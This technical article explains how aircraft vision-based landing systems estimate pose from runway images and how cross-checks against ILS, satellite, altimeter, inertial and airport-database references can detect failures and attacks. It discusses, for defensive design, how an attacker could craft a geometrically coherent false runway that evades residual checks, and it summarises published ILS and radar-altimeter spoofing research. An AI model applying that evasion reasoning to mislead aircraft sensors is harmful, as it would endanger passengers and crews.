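# Sensor fusion and plausibility cross-checks as defenses against attacked aircraft vision

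## How a camera guides an aircraft to a runway, and what an attack changes

In vision-based landing, software recognises the runway in images from an onboard camera and works out the aircraft's position relative to it during the approach. Existing automatic landing systems depend on either the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams come from transmitters beside the runway, or satellite signals, the leader of an Airbus vision project told the trade publication AIN (2020). A camera needs neither, so it could serve airports with little ground equipment, and it keeps working where someone is jamming satellite navigation.

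A neural network trained on runway images recognises the runway. It can give a badly wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble, either by accident or because of an attack. The usual defence in both cases is to use other information as well, such as satellite positions, inertial measurements, radio beams, airport surveys and the previous second of video. How well this protects the aircraft depends on what the camera system does with a picture.

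### From picture to position

Most published designs follow the same sequence. The software first finds the runway in the frame, because even a large runway fills only a small part of the picture from a few kilometres away. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that a real system typically has to crop the runway out of the full image before it can measure anything precisely. If several runways are in view, the software must also choose one. In the pipeline that Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested at Airbus for *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, the detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and the software keeps the one with the highest score above 0.25. A slight change in the image can give a different candidate the highest score, and all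 later steps then use the wrong object.

Next the network locates keypoints, which are runway features whose locations are known, usually the four corners. The network of Valentin and colleagues produces a heat map for each corner and averages over it to estimate the corner's position at a resolution finer than one pixel, with a standard deviation to express its uncertainty. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus system that finds the runway and locates its corners in a single pass, then gives each corner a calibrated error ellipse.

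A corner in a picture is only a pair of pixel coordinates, so the software must match it to a physical corner of a particular runway, whose surveyed latitude, longitude and elevation come from an aeronautical database. With the matches in hand it solves for the pose, meaning the position and orientation of the aircraft relative to the runway. The name of this calculation is Perspective-n-Point, or PnP. It searches for the pose β from which the surveyed points ξ would appear closest to where the network found them:

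$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_k \left\| \hat{y}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid \beta) \right\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}}$$

Here ŷ is the pixel position that the network reports for corner k, proj maps a point on the ground to its position in the camera image, and Σ is the reported uncertainty, which gives less certain corners less weight. The residual is the mismatch that remains at the best pose. Four corners supply eight pixel coordinates and a full pose has six unknowns (three for position, three for orientation), which leaves two spare coordinates for detecting errors. Some designs take the orientation from the inertial system and solve only for position. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that this shrinks the bounds on position error by roughly a factor of ten.

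The last step passes the result to guidance. In the system of Klushyn and colleagues, the position and its uncertainty enter an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's state and corrects it with each new measurement. The designers left out smoothing and tracking between frames because the filter assumes that successive measurements have unrelated errors. The vision stage therefore doesn't compare a frame with earlier ones, so a sudden jump in its output has to be detected elsewhere in the system.

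Some systems work differently. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) describes an earlier prototype built partly on classical feature matching. Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Landing Guidance Through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, track the runway from frame to frame before extracting keypoints. Close to the ground, the runway's near corners leave the frame, and a solver that uses only keypoints loses redundancy or fails. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) therefore proposes detecting the runway's lines as well, but does not measure how this affects pose accuracy.

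### How far the technology has come

Airbus landed an A350-1000 by camera in April 2020. Warwick's *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* describes the flight as closed-loop, meaning that the image-recognition software steered the aircraft. The project made more than 500 flights, according to ASDNews' *Airbus Concludes ATTOL With Fully Autonomous Flight Tests* (2020), but about 450 of them only gathered video. Six flights tested autonomous operation, with five take-offs and landings each. Those thirty landings show that the loop can work, but they are far too few to establish whether failures are rarer than one in many thousands, as they must be.

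Airbus followed this in 2022 by starting a demonstrator for landing and taxiing after a crew member becomes incapacitated (Acubed, *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation*). A further three-year project ended in October 2026 after 500 hours of testing, but Comoglio (2026) reports in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* that the testing was on the tarmac, so it adds little evidence that the technology works for landing.

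Research has moved from simulated images to real ones. Klushyn and colleagues trained and tested a model on more than a million images from onboard cameras, taken by day and night from about 6 km out to touchdown. The model's keypoint uncertainties matched its actual errors well in ordinary conditions. In fog at Charlotte, which the training data did not cover, the model failed in several frames, and its uncertainties did not consistently reflect the failures. Accuracy on public data is still rough, with Theau and Ducoffe measuring a median position error of about 200 m, or 5.9%, on 1,000 images from LARDv2, an open runway dataset. Most of that error probably lies along the approach path, since distance is the hardest thing to judge when looking at a runway head-on.

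Approved use is much further off. Airbus (2026) said in June that its current landing application was still in research and "far from commercial certification". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet answered the public comments by September 2026, and that a second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Regulators do approve automatic landing. *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2026) reports that Brazilian, American and European regulators have certified a light jet with an automatic emergency landing system, but that is no precedent for trusting a learned camera system.

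### What the camera can be compared with

An aircraft on approach has several other sources of information:

- The inertial reference system senses rotation and acceleration with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and gives orientation and short-term motion without any outside signal.
- Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, give position from the timing of satellite signals, and augmentation from satellites (SBAS) or from the airport (GBAS) adds corrections and warnings.
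- The ILS gives sideways guidance from its localizer beam and vertical guidance from its glide slope beam, although an attacker with a transmitter can imitate both.
- The radar altimeter times a radio echo to measure height above the ground directly below.
- The airport database holds the surveyed position and dimensions of each runway, and so determines how the real one should look from any given place.
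- Earlier video frames, together with the limits on how fast an aircraft can move and turn, restrict where it can be now.

The camera chain already uses two of these sources, because PnP needs the database and may take its orientation from the inertial system. A source used to produce a result cannot independently check it.

Aviation has specific terms for how far to trust such a system. Bruvik and colleagues define integrity as the probability that the system is working correctly or, if faulty, declares itself unavailable. The alert limit is the largest navigation error tolerable for the operation. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the safe limit without a timely alert. A protection level is a bound on the error, computed in flight and compared with the alert limit. Continuity is the ability to complete an operation without an unplanned loss of guidance. False alarms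 reduce continuity, and breaking off an approach unnecessarily carries its own safety risk, so designers cannot simply make every check as sensitive as possible.

A designer can use a second source in two ways. A cross-check compares two values and then accepts or rejects. Fusion combines them into one estimate. Suppose the camera puts the aircraft 10 m right of the centreline with a standard deviation of 1 m, while the satellite receiver puts it on the centreline with a standard deviation of 2 m (the numbers are invented). Fusion that weights each source by the inverse of its variance gives

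$$\frac{10/1^2 + 0/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = 8 \text{ m}$$

so if the camera is the false one, most of its error survives. A cross-check would instead compare the 10 m gap with its expected scatter, √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 m, and raise an alarm at about four and a half times that. It would not tell the crew which of the two is wrong. Practical systems often do both, testing each measurement before they blend it in, but fusion without the test gives an overconfident camera extra influence. Klushyn and colleagues warn of exactly this for their own filter in conditions outside the training data.

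### Faults and attacks

When fog hides a threshold or the network mistakes a taxiway edge for a runway edge, the resulting error can be in any direction, and it escapes the monitor only by chance. An attacker can deliberately choose an error that the monitor misses.

Faults and attacks differ first in their probabilities. Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently, each with probability 1 in 10,000 in their worked case. They chose that figure without failure statistics, which nobody yet has for these networks. On that assumption, all four corners fail together about once in 10¹⁶ images, rarely enough that a designer could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who changes how the runway looks can move all four corners at once, so multiplying the four probabilities is meaningless. The aviation literature does not always distinguish faults from attacks. The same paper lists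 spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts, alongside satellite clock jumps as examples of faults. Years of monitoring can be used to estimate how often clocks jump, but are little help in estimating how often somebody will decide to attack.

The second difference is geometric. PnP solves for a pose that fits the corners, so if false corners fit a valid pose, it returns that pose with no extra residual. Bruvik and colleagues show that the protection level would be infinite without limits on the kinds of error allowed. Their bound is finite because they restrict the faults, and with only four corners and unknown orientation, the restriction allows just one bad corner at a time. An attacker can deliberately choose errors that fit a valid pose, which random faults would do only by chance. The result is a coherent false runway, a set of false keypoints that agree with each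 other because they fit a real runway seen from a wrong position.

An attacker may cause a false output by altering the scene in front of the camera, shining or projecting light into it, or tampering with data, including the navigation database and the images on their way to the network. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) lists adversarial patches and optical deception among the threats to aircraft cameras, and corruption among the threats to databases. Database corruption is easy to overlook because it leaves the image unchanged. If every surveyed corner is off by 10 m in the same direction, the computed position is also off by 10 m, again with no residual.

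### A worked example: 10 metres to one side

The checks that follow all use one example. The runway is 3 km long and 50 m wide. The aircraft is on the centreline, 2 km from the threshold, descending on a 3-degree path at 70 m/s, so it will reach the threshold in about 29 seconds. The runway dimensions and the camera come from Bruvik and colleagues. The camera has a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 micrometres wide, which gives a focal length of 25 mm / 3.4 µm, or about 7,350 pixels. The attack shifts the vision system's position estimate 10 m to the right of the aircraft's true position.

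For a camera looking along the runway, a sideways displacement Δx moves a point at distance Z across the image by

$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,\Delta x}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length in pixels. The near corners are 2,000 m away and must move by 7,350 × 10 / 2,000 ≈ 37 pixels. For the far corners, at 5,000 m, the figure is 7,350 × 10 / 5,000 ≈ 15 pixels. All four move left, as they would if the aircraft really were further right.

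| | Near corners | Far corners |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the aircraft | 2,000 m | 5,000 m |
| Width of that runway end in the image | 184 pixels | 74 pixels |
| Depth below the horizon in the image | 385 pixels | 154 pixels |
| Movement needed for a false 10 m | 37 pixels | 15 pixels |

(The depths assume a height of 105 m, with the path meeting the ground at the threshold. Real glide paths touch down a little further along, which leaves the sideways figures alone.)

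These movements are much larger than the one pixel of random error that Bruvik and colleagues assume, but they add nothing to the residual because a real pose produces exactly the same movements. The near and far corners must move in the right proportion. If all four corners moved left by 37 pixels, the image would match a camera turned by about 0.3 degrees, and a system that takes its orientation from the inertial reference would find a poor fit. It would also find a poor fit if only one near corner moved 37 pixels. Without the inertial reference, the attacker can be less precise, because rolling the aircraft by about 5.5 degrees shifts the corners sideways by almost the same 37 and 15 pixels. Only small vertical movements, about 9 pixels at the near corners, distinguish the roll from the displacement.

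An autopilot that acted on the report would steer left until the reported offset reached zero. The aircraft would then be 10 m left of the centreline, with 15 m of runway between its centre and the edge. To sustain the error until then, the false corners have to keep moving in the image as the aircraft approaches. At 1 km from the threshold, a 10 m error requires a shift of 74 pixels at the near corners and 18 at the far ones. If the change is fixed to the ground, the shift adjusts automatically, but a change made in the image data has to be updated as the aircraft moves.

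## Choosing references: ILS, satellite landing systems, radar altimeter and inertial sensors

When four false corners move in the right proportion, the camera's own residual stays small, so detecting them requires a measurement from another instrument. This can be a single quantity, such as the angle from a localizer receiver or the distance from a radar altimeter, rather than a full pose. The usual method is to calculate what the other instrument would read if the camera's pose were correct, then subtract the actual reading.

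Every such comparison must be corrected for position and timing. The instruments sit in different parts of the aircraft. If the camera is 20 m ahead of the localizer antenna and the aircraft is pointing 5 degrees into a crosswind, the two are 1.7 m apart sideways. The instruments also give readings at different times, and an aircraft flying at 70 m/s moves 7 m along the approach in a tenth of a second.

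### The localizer

The localizer antenna normally stands beyond the far end of the runway and transmits two tones, at 90 Hz and 150 Hz. For an arriving pilot, the 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left of the centreline and the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right. The receiver measures this imbalance, called the difference in depth of modulation (DDM), which is zero on the centreline.

The international standard for these signals is Annex 10 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka (2021) has adopted as national rules. It sets the nominal sensitivity at 0.00145 DDM per metre at the threshold, and the needle reaches full scale at 0.155. Since the beam fans out from the antenna, sensitivity falls with distance:

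$$\mathrm{DDM} = 0.00145\; y\; \frac{D}{D+x}$$

Here y is the sideways offset in metres, x the distance to the threshold, and D the distance from the threshold to the antenna. In the running example the runway is 3 km long, so D is about 3,300 m if the antenna stands 300 m beyond the end. If the camera reports that the aircraft is 10 m right of the centreline at 2 km, the receiver should read 0.0090 DDM, or 5.8% of full scale, but it reads zero because the aircraft is actually on the centreline.

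The localizer's own errors determine whether that gap is meaningful. ILS installations come in three categories, of which Category III supports landings in the worst visibility.

| Annex 10 limit | At the threshold | At 2 km in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale deflection | 107 m | 172 m |
| Category I alignment error | 10.3 m | 16.6 m |
| Category II alignment error | 7.5 m | 12.0 m |
| Category III alignment error | 3.0 m | 4.8 m |
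| Category III shift that triggers the monitor | 6.0 m | 9.6 m |

The standard limits localizer misalignment at the threshold to 10.5 m for Category I, or to 0.015 DDM if that is less, which is 10.3 m at nominal sensitivity. At 2 km the same misalignment amounts to nearly 17 m, so the camera's false 10 m is only about 60% of the error a compliant localizer might contribute by itself.

Bends add to this. Reflections from buildings, vehicles and other aircraft distort the beam, so the course weaves from side to side as the aircraft descends. For Category I, Annex 10 requires bends to stay, with 95% probability, within a limit that falls steadily from 0.031 DDM at 7.5 km from the threshold to 0.015 DDM at 1,050 m. At 2 km the limit works out to 0.017 DDM, or 19 m.

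Suppose a designer sets the alarm at 10 m. If the bends follow a normal distribution and only just meet the limit, their standard deviation is about 10 m, and an accurate camera on a perfectly aligned course would trigger the alarm around 30% of the time. To limit false alarms from bends to 1 reading in 10,000, the threshold must be 3.9 standard deviations, or 38 m. Allowing for misalignment raises it to about 55 m, more than twice the distance from the centreline to the runway edge. That threshold would detect a camera that had locked on to a parallel runway but miss a 10 m error.

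Many localizers perform much better than the standard requires, and a designer who knows a runway's measured errors can allow for those instead. Records from flight calibrations, which Sri Lanka's rules call for at least once a year, could supply those measurements. A Category III localizer also permits a tighter threshold, though its monitor removes the signal only after the course has shifted by the equivalent of 9.6 m at 2 km, and has 2 seconds to act. The time limit for Category I is 10 seconds, during which an aircraft flies 700 m.

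The comparison must also account for the aircraft's attitude and position. When the aircraft is on the course line but banked 20 degrees, a Category I localizer may add an error of 0.016 DDM, about 18 m here. Transport Canada warns that some antenna faults create false courses more than 8 degrees from the centreline without the monitor detecting them. It tells pilots to confirm the localizer against heading and other aids before final descent. A camera check should likewise wait until the aircraft is established on the approach.

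### Glide slope and altimeters

The glide slope uses the same two tones in the vertical plane, from an antenna beside the touchdown zone. *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems* (Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues, 2019) gives full-scale deflection as 0.7 degrees above or below the path. At 2 km that is 24 m, so a 10 m height error moves the needle by 41% of full scale, while the same error sideways moves the localizer needle by 6%. Annex 10 allows the path angle to be wrong by 0.225 degrees (8 m at 2 km) for a Category I or II installation and 0.12 degrees (4 m) for Category III. A 10 m height error is therefore near the smallest that the glide slope can expose, and a sideways error does not change its reading.

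It also misses errors along the approach path. Suppose the camera places the aircraft 200 m too far back, about the median error that the Airbus researchers measured on public images. If the false position lies on the same 3-degree line, the predicted glide slope reading is still zero. But the false position is also about 10 m too high, so measuring height directly can reveal the error. Distance measuring equipment (DME), a radio aid that gives the range to a ground station, can reveal it too. Annex 10 recommends either DME or marker beacons at ILS runways so that crews can verify the glide path.

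At 105 m the radar altimeter is typically accurate to about 3%, or 3 m, which would be good enough to expose a 10 m height error if the ground were flat and level with the runway. Before the threshold it often isn't. The expected reading is

$$h_{\mathrm{radar}} = h_{\mathrm{camera}} + E_{\mathrm{threshold}} - E_{\mathrm{ground}}$$

where h_camera is the camera's height above the threshold and the two E terms are the elevations of the threshold and of the ground under the aircraft. Over a valley 20 m below the runway, the altimeter correctly reads 125 m when the camera correctly reports 105 m. A monitor without terrain data would raise an alarm. Worse, over a 10 m rise, a camera reporting 10 m too low would agree perfectly with the radar altimeter. Trees and buildings cause the same trouble, and terrain data may not include them. The comparison becomes much cleaner once the aircraft crosses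 the threshold, when little time remains to act on it.

Terrain does not affect a barometric altimeter, which converts air pressure into height above sea level. The monitor then subtracts the runway elevation. The result depends on the local pressure setting, and an error of 1 hectopascal shifts it by about 8 m. Cold air also causes an error. At 20 °C below standard temperature, the aircraft is about 8% lower than indicated, or 8 m at a height of 100 m. Because errors in the barometric and radar altimeters have unrelated causes, agreement between the two is stronger evidence of the aircraft's height than either reading alone, though neither can detect a sideways error.

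### Satellite positions

A satellite receiver gives the latitude, longitude and height of its antenna. Subtracting the surveyed position of the threshold and rotating the result to line up with the runway gives distance, sideways offset and height. The two heights need a common reference before subtraction, because satellite receivers measure height from a mathematical ellipsoid while airport elevations refer to mean sea level, and these references can differ by tens of metres.

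Augmentation makes satellite positioning good enough for landing. SBAS covers large regions, while GBAS covers the area around one airport. Single-frequency GBAS guides aircraft down to a decision height of 200 feet (about 60 m), the limit for a Category I approach (*Optimal Parameter Inflation to Enhance the Availability of Single-Frequency GBAS*, 2021).

For such approaches ICAO requires an accuracy of 16 m horizontally and 4 to 6 m vertically, 95% of the time, but typical errors are around a metre. If the camera and the satellite position each have a sideways standard deviation of 1 m, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.4 m. A threshold of 5.5 m then gives 1 false alarm in 10,000 readings, and the false 10 m offset would clearly exceed it.

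A designer can't assume typical errors, though. The largest source of error is the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere that delays the signals. A single-frequency GBAS ground station cannot directly measure how the delay varies from place to place, so existing systems assume that the worst variation on record for the region is always present. This makes the error bound a designer can prove larger than the typical error.

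Satellite navigation is the only one of these references that gives a tight check on lateral position at most runways, but jamming can make it unavailable. This is a problem because resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for fitting a camera.

### The inertial unit

Software integrates the inertial unit's measurements to estimate orientation, velocity and position. Position errors grow with time, so the unit is most useful for orientation and short-term motion. Airliner-grade units are typically accurate to about 0.1 degrees in pitch and roll and a few tenths of a degree in heading.

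This makes roll a very effective check against careless attacks. If the false corners in the running example led the solver to report a 5.5-degree roll instead of a sideways shift, that roll would differ from the inertial unit's reading by more than 50 times the unit's normal error. Heading is a weaker check because moving all four corners left by 37 pixels imitates a turn of 0.3 degrees, which is no larger than the heading error a designer might have to tolerate, or a small camera-mounting error. If the corners fit a pure 10 m displacement, the solver's camera orientation is correct, so comparing it with the inertial unit's would not detect the attack.

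The designer must check where data labeled inertial comes from. Many aircraft blend satellite and inertial measurements into one position, so a false satellite signal can corrupt both references. Only the unblended inertial output provides an independent check.

### Deceiving the ILS

Annex 10 allows a localizer at the two highest integrity levels to radiate false guidance in no more than 1 in 2 billion landings. That limit covers only the airport's transmitter and doesn't account for signals someone else might transmit on the same frequency.

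At Northeastern University, Sathaye and colleagues exposed two handheld aviation receivers to genuine and false ILS signals at the same time in a shielded setting, and found that they could control the needle. ILS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver cannot tell who sent them.

Sathaye and colleagues then connected their system to X-Plane 11, a flight simulator whose certified versions count towards pilot training. With a fixed false deviation, the needle would have shown the same error however the aircraft manoeuvred, and a pilot would have suspected a broken instrument. Their software therefore followed the aircraft's position and continually recalculated the false guidance, so the needle responded to steering as a pilot would expect but centred on the wrong line. They saw no abrupt change in the readings when the false guidance took over.

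They ran five automatic landings at each setting. A false localizer course offset by 0.5 degrees produced touchdowns about 18 m from the centreline, 1 degree produced about 35 m, and 1.5 degrees about 52 m. These results fit simple geometry for a touchdown roughly 2 km from the localizer antenna. On the longer runway in the running example, that distance would be closer to 3 km, and a 0.5-degree offset would put the aircraft 26 m from the centreline, just past the runway edge.

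They report that a glide slope change of only 0.1 degrees moved the touchdown almost 800 m beyond the normal zone. Geometry does not explain so large an effect, since 0.1 degrees is 3.5 m of height at 2 km, and the difference shrinks as the aircraft gets closer. Much of the effect may come from the simulator's automatic landing function, so the sideways results are safer to apply to other aircraft.

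A working camera could expose such an attack, but only with a reasonably tight threshold. A false course of 0.5 degrees displaces the aircraft by 46 m at 2 km, so the 55 m threshold that a barely compliant Category I localizer requires would not detect it. The runway-specific allowances described earlier therefore matter for detecting both false camera data and a false ILS signal.

Sathaye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the attack on a real aircraft, and that the power an attacker needs depends on the airframe and where its antennas are. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) judged that a ground attacker would have to be close to the airport perimeter. Airport monitors look for drift in the genuine signal. Smith and colleagues note that little public information exists on this monitoring, so it is hard to tell whether a false signal would set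 off an alarm.

*Wireless attacks on aircraft instrument landing systems* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, reports that a pilot and a security expert the researchers consulted doubted that such an attack would usually cause a crash. ILS malfunctions are familiar to pilots, who train for them. In a Category I approach, the crew must also see the runway by about 60 m above the ground or break off the landing. Sathaye and colleagues agree that the danger is greatest in Category III, where the decision may come as low as 15 m. A learned camera system that replaces the pilot's view removes part of this protection, because the pilot who would have noticed the misalignment is no longer looking or no longer in the cockpit.

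Sathaye and colleagues are pessimistic about countermeasures. Cryptographic authentication would stop forged signals but not genuine ones that an attacker records and replays, and the other radio aids have their own weaknesses. They suggest adapting methods for detecting false satellite signals, or building a new positioning system that verifies distance through two-way communication, though such a system would need further work before it could be widely deployed. The alternatives they list are all radio aids and don't include inertial units or cameras, which don't share the weakness they identify.

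Smith and colleagues tested 30 professional pilots, all qualified on the Airbus A320 or related aircraft, in a simulator. In one scenario, they moved the false glide slope 2.05 km along the runway, which places the aircraft 107 m too high at every point while the needle stays centred. A radar altimeter, a barometric altimeter or a camera would each reveal an error that large. So would the lights beside the runway that show pilots whether they are above the correct path. The attacks in this scenario and two others led to go-arounds, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions. The simulator could not model genuine and false ILS signals together, so the study provides evidence about how crews respond but little about whether the deception would work over radio.

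### Interference and false signals in the other references

Mobile phone networks can unintentionally interfere with radar altimeters, which detect faint echoes between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz. Regulators have opened neighbouring frequencies to powerful 5G transmitters, and interference can produce a wrong height or none at all. A wrong height can be disastrous, as it was in 2009, before 5G networks existed, when a faulty radar altimeter caused the automation of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 to reduce thrust on approach to Amsterdam and the aircraft crashed.

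*Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in July, gives airlines until December 30, 2030 to fit altimeters that tolerate the new signals in the contiguous United States, and most other operators until October 31, 2034. Canada relaxed its protections around airports on July 1, 2026, and from that date the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) bars aircraft with older altimeters from automatic landings and from Category II and III approaches there. A cross-check that relies on the radar altimeter has to account for such restrictions, because an altimeter unfit for automatic landing is a poor reference for checking a camera.

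The new standard does little to protect against a deliberate attacker. It requires altimeters to keep working with interference of up to 9.5 decibels of power density (relative to one watt per square metre per megahertz) in most of the neighbouring spectrum, but only −82 decibels inside their own band, which is more than a billion times weaker. Filters can reject signals from a phone mast on another frequency, but not a false echo on the frequency the altimeter has to receive.

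In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) built equipment that used false echoes to make a car's radar report a distance and speed that were wrong but consistent with each other. Radar altimeters use the same frequency-sweeping principle, but their frequencies, geometry and signal processing differ, so the result does not transfer directly. It still suggests that checking an altimeter's height against its own rate of change is weak protection. Comparing that rate with the inertial and barometric vertical speed is better. Most airliners carry two or three radar altimeters, which helps when one fails, but a false signal from the ground could reach all of them.

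Even a brief false reading can be disruptive. In another of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, pilots heard a false terrain warning at about 500 feet, of the kind that a deceived altimeter could trigger. Twenty of the 30 pilots abandoned the first approach, and 11 of those 20 switched the warning system off on the second. An attacker who can't make a camera monitor accept a false position may still be able to make crews stop using it.

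GBAS adds a radio link that carries the corrections and the information on how far to trust them, so a forged message could in principle corrupt both the position and the warning. The risk is hard to judge because there is much less public research on this link than on ILS. Accidental interference is better understood. The ILS localizer for the opposite landing direction stands before the threshold, so a landing aircraft flies over it and might lose the GBAS broadcast. Annex 10 therefore requires that localizer to stay off during the most demanding low-visibility GBAS landings, unless the airport can show that its signal does no harm. Jamming would have the same visible effect as this interference, a sudden loss of GBAS guidance.

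SBAS and GBAS also depend on satellite signals that are weak and predictable enough to imitate. False signals from a single transmitter can be more similar in strength than signals from real satellites at different points in the sky. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes detecting this similarity from measurements that standard receivers already make, without special antennas. After such a warning, a monitor could stop treating the satellite position as evidence against the camera.

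### The references compared

The accuracies below are for the running example at 2 km. The ILS figures are the limits in Annex 10, and the others are typical values.

| Reference | What it checks | Accuracy | Availability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | Sideways position | Category I: alignment 17 m, bends 19 m; Category III: alignment 5 m | Runways with ILS | No authentication; the monitor checks only the airport's own signal |
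| Glide slope | Vertical angle to the touchdown zone | Category I: 8 m; Category III: 4 m | Runways with ILS | As for the localizer; misses errors along the path |
| SBAS | All three position axes | About 1 m; required horizontal accuracy 16 m | Large regions | Jamming and false satellite signals |
| GBAS | All three position axes | About 1 m or better | Equipped airports only | As for SBAS, plus its own radio link |
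| Radar altimeter | Height above the ground below | About 3 m | Most airliners, anywhere with usable terrain data | Uneven terrain, 5G interference, false echoes |
| Barometric altimeter | Height above sea level | About 8 m per hectopascal of setting error | Everywhere | Wrong pressure setting, cold air |
| Inertial unit | Orientation and short-term motion | Roll and pitch 0.1°, heading a few tenths of a degree | Everywhere | Position drift; may include satellite data |

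## Checking the detected runway against surveyed airport data and synthetic vision

Airport databases record where each runway's corners are, so software can predict where the runway should appear in the camera image, using the aircraft's position from satellites and its orientation from an inertial unit. It can then compare the predicted outline with the one the vision model found. This tests the runway's position, shape and markings, and whether a runway should be in view at all.

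### Predicting the outline

The system should first take the intended runway from the flight plan or the controller's clearance, not from the camera. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reports that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The software that Theau and Ducoffe tested pairs the corners of its most confident detection with stored coordinates. If that detection is a parallel runway 400 m to the left of the intended one, the solver places the aircraft 400 m right of the centreline, and an autopilot would steer towards the wrong runway.

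An aircraft's position doesn't always identify the runway it is approaching. Bougacha and colleagues accept a runway as a target if the aircraft is within 3 degrees of its centreline, measured from the threshold. At 6 km that is 314 m on either side, so when an aircraft is lined up with one of two closely spaced runways, both qualify as targets.

The software then looks up the runway. The landing system Kraïem, Cassaro and colleagues describe in *A vision-based control solution for autonomous approach and landing of an airliner* needs the runway's length, width and heading and the coordinates of one end, which together give the four corners. The elevation of both ends also matters because few runways are perfectly level.

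Next comes the projection into the image. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust and Real-time Visual-Inertial Pose Estimation for Fixed-wing Aircraft Landing*, convert each corner's latitude, longitude and altitude into Earth-centred coordinates, then into a position relative to the aircraft, and finally into the camera's own axes and pixels. In compact form:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\end{pmatrix} = R_{\mathrm{mount}}\left[R_{\mathrm{attitude}}\,(P_{\mathrm{corner}} - P_{\mathrm{aircraft}}) - \ell\right], \qquad u = f\,\frac{x}{z}, \quad v = f\,\frac{y}{z}$$

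The two P terms are positions in local axes. R_attitude converts these to the aircraft's axes, R_mount then converts them to the camera's axes, and ℓ is the offset from the satellite antenna to the camera. The corner should appear at pixel coordinates u and v, measured from the image centre.

The last step is to measure the gap between the predicted and detected runway. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that produces this gap for approaches with controlled sensor errors, poor visibility and inconsistent airport data, conditions that crews can't safely reproduce in flight. Because the true pose is known in simulation, the gap contains only the vision model's error. In flight, it also includes errors in the pose used for the projection.

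### Which features to compare

The table below shows how the false 10 m in the running example affects each measure. Overlap is the area both outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The vanishing point is where the two runway edges would meet if extended. Aspect ratio is the outline's height in the image divided by its width at the near end.

| Measure | Effect of the false 10 m | Exposes | Misses |
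|---|---|---|---|
| Corner distance | 37 pixels at the near end, 15 at the far end | A runway in the wrong place | Small displacements hidden by heading error |
| Overlap | Falls from 1 to 0.67 | A taxiway or another runway, with no overlap at all | Small displacements hidden by heading error |
| Vanishing point | None | All corners shifted equally, or a false heading | Any pure displacement |
| Edge angles | From 13.4° on each side to 18.4° and 8.1° | Sideways and height errors | Errors along the runway at constant height |
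| Aspect ratio | None (stays at 1.26) | Wrong length or width | Sideways displacement |
| Markings and lights | None | A taxiway or the wrong runway | A false runway with convincing paint |

A taxiway is the easiest of these to catch. If it is 23 m wide and the same length as the runway, its aspect ratio is 2.7 instead of 1.26. If it lies 180 m to one side, its near corners are about 660 pixels from where the runway's should be. Its edge lights are also blue, whereas a runway's are mostly white.

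The runway's apparent width is a good check on distance. If an attacker makes the runway look 10% narrower, the solver places the aircraft about 200 m too far back, and this error may not show up at all in the glide slope check. The near end of the runway should be 184 pixels wide but measures about 166, and an error in heading or pitch hardly affects that difference.

Painted runway numbers are of limited help because the camera sees them at a shallow angle. A digit 9 m long covers fewer than 2 pixels of image height at 2 km and does not reach 10 pixels until about 350 m from the threshold. The threshold stripes are easier to count than the digits are to read, and their number indicates the runway's width (12 stripes for 45 m, 8 for 30 m).

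Edge angles and the vanishing point remain usable after the near corners leave the frame. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* mentions an earlier network that outputs both without finding corners first.

If the prediction puts a runway in the frame but the model finds none, either weather is hiding the runway or something has suppressed the detection. The airport's visibility report helps to distinguish the two. If the airport reports 10 km visibility and the model can't find a runway 2 km away, the model has probably failed or come under attack. A detection where the prediction puts no runway is equally suspect.

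### How large the gap can be when nothing is wrong

A rotation of 0.1° moves the image by 7,350 × 0.00175 ≈ 13 pixels, so small angular errors make up most of the error budget. The figures below are for one standard deviation of each error and include only sideways movement.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Near corners | Far corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial heading | 0.3° | 38 pixels | 38 pixels |
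| Camera mounting | 0.1° | 13 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Timing | 0.05 s while turning at 1° per second | 6 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Satellite position | 1 m | 3.7 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Runway survey | 1 m | 3.7 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
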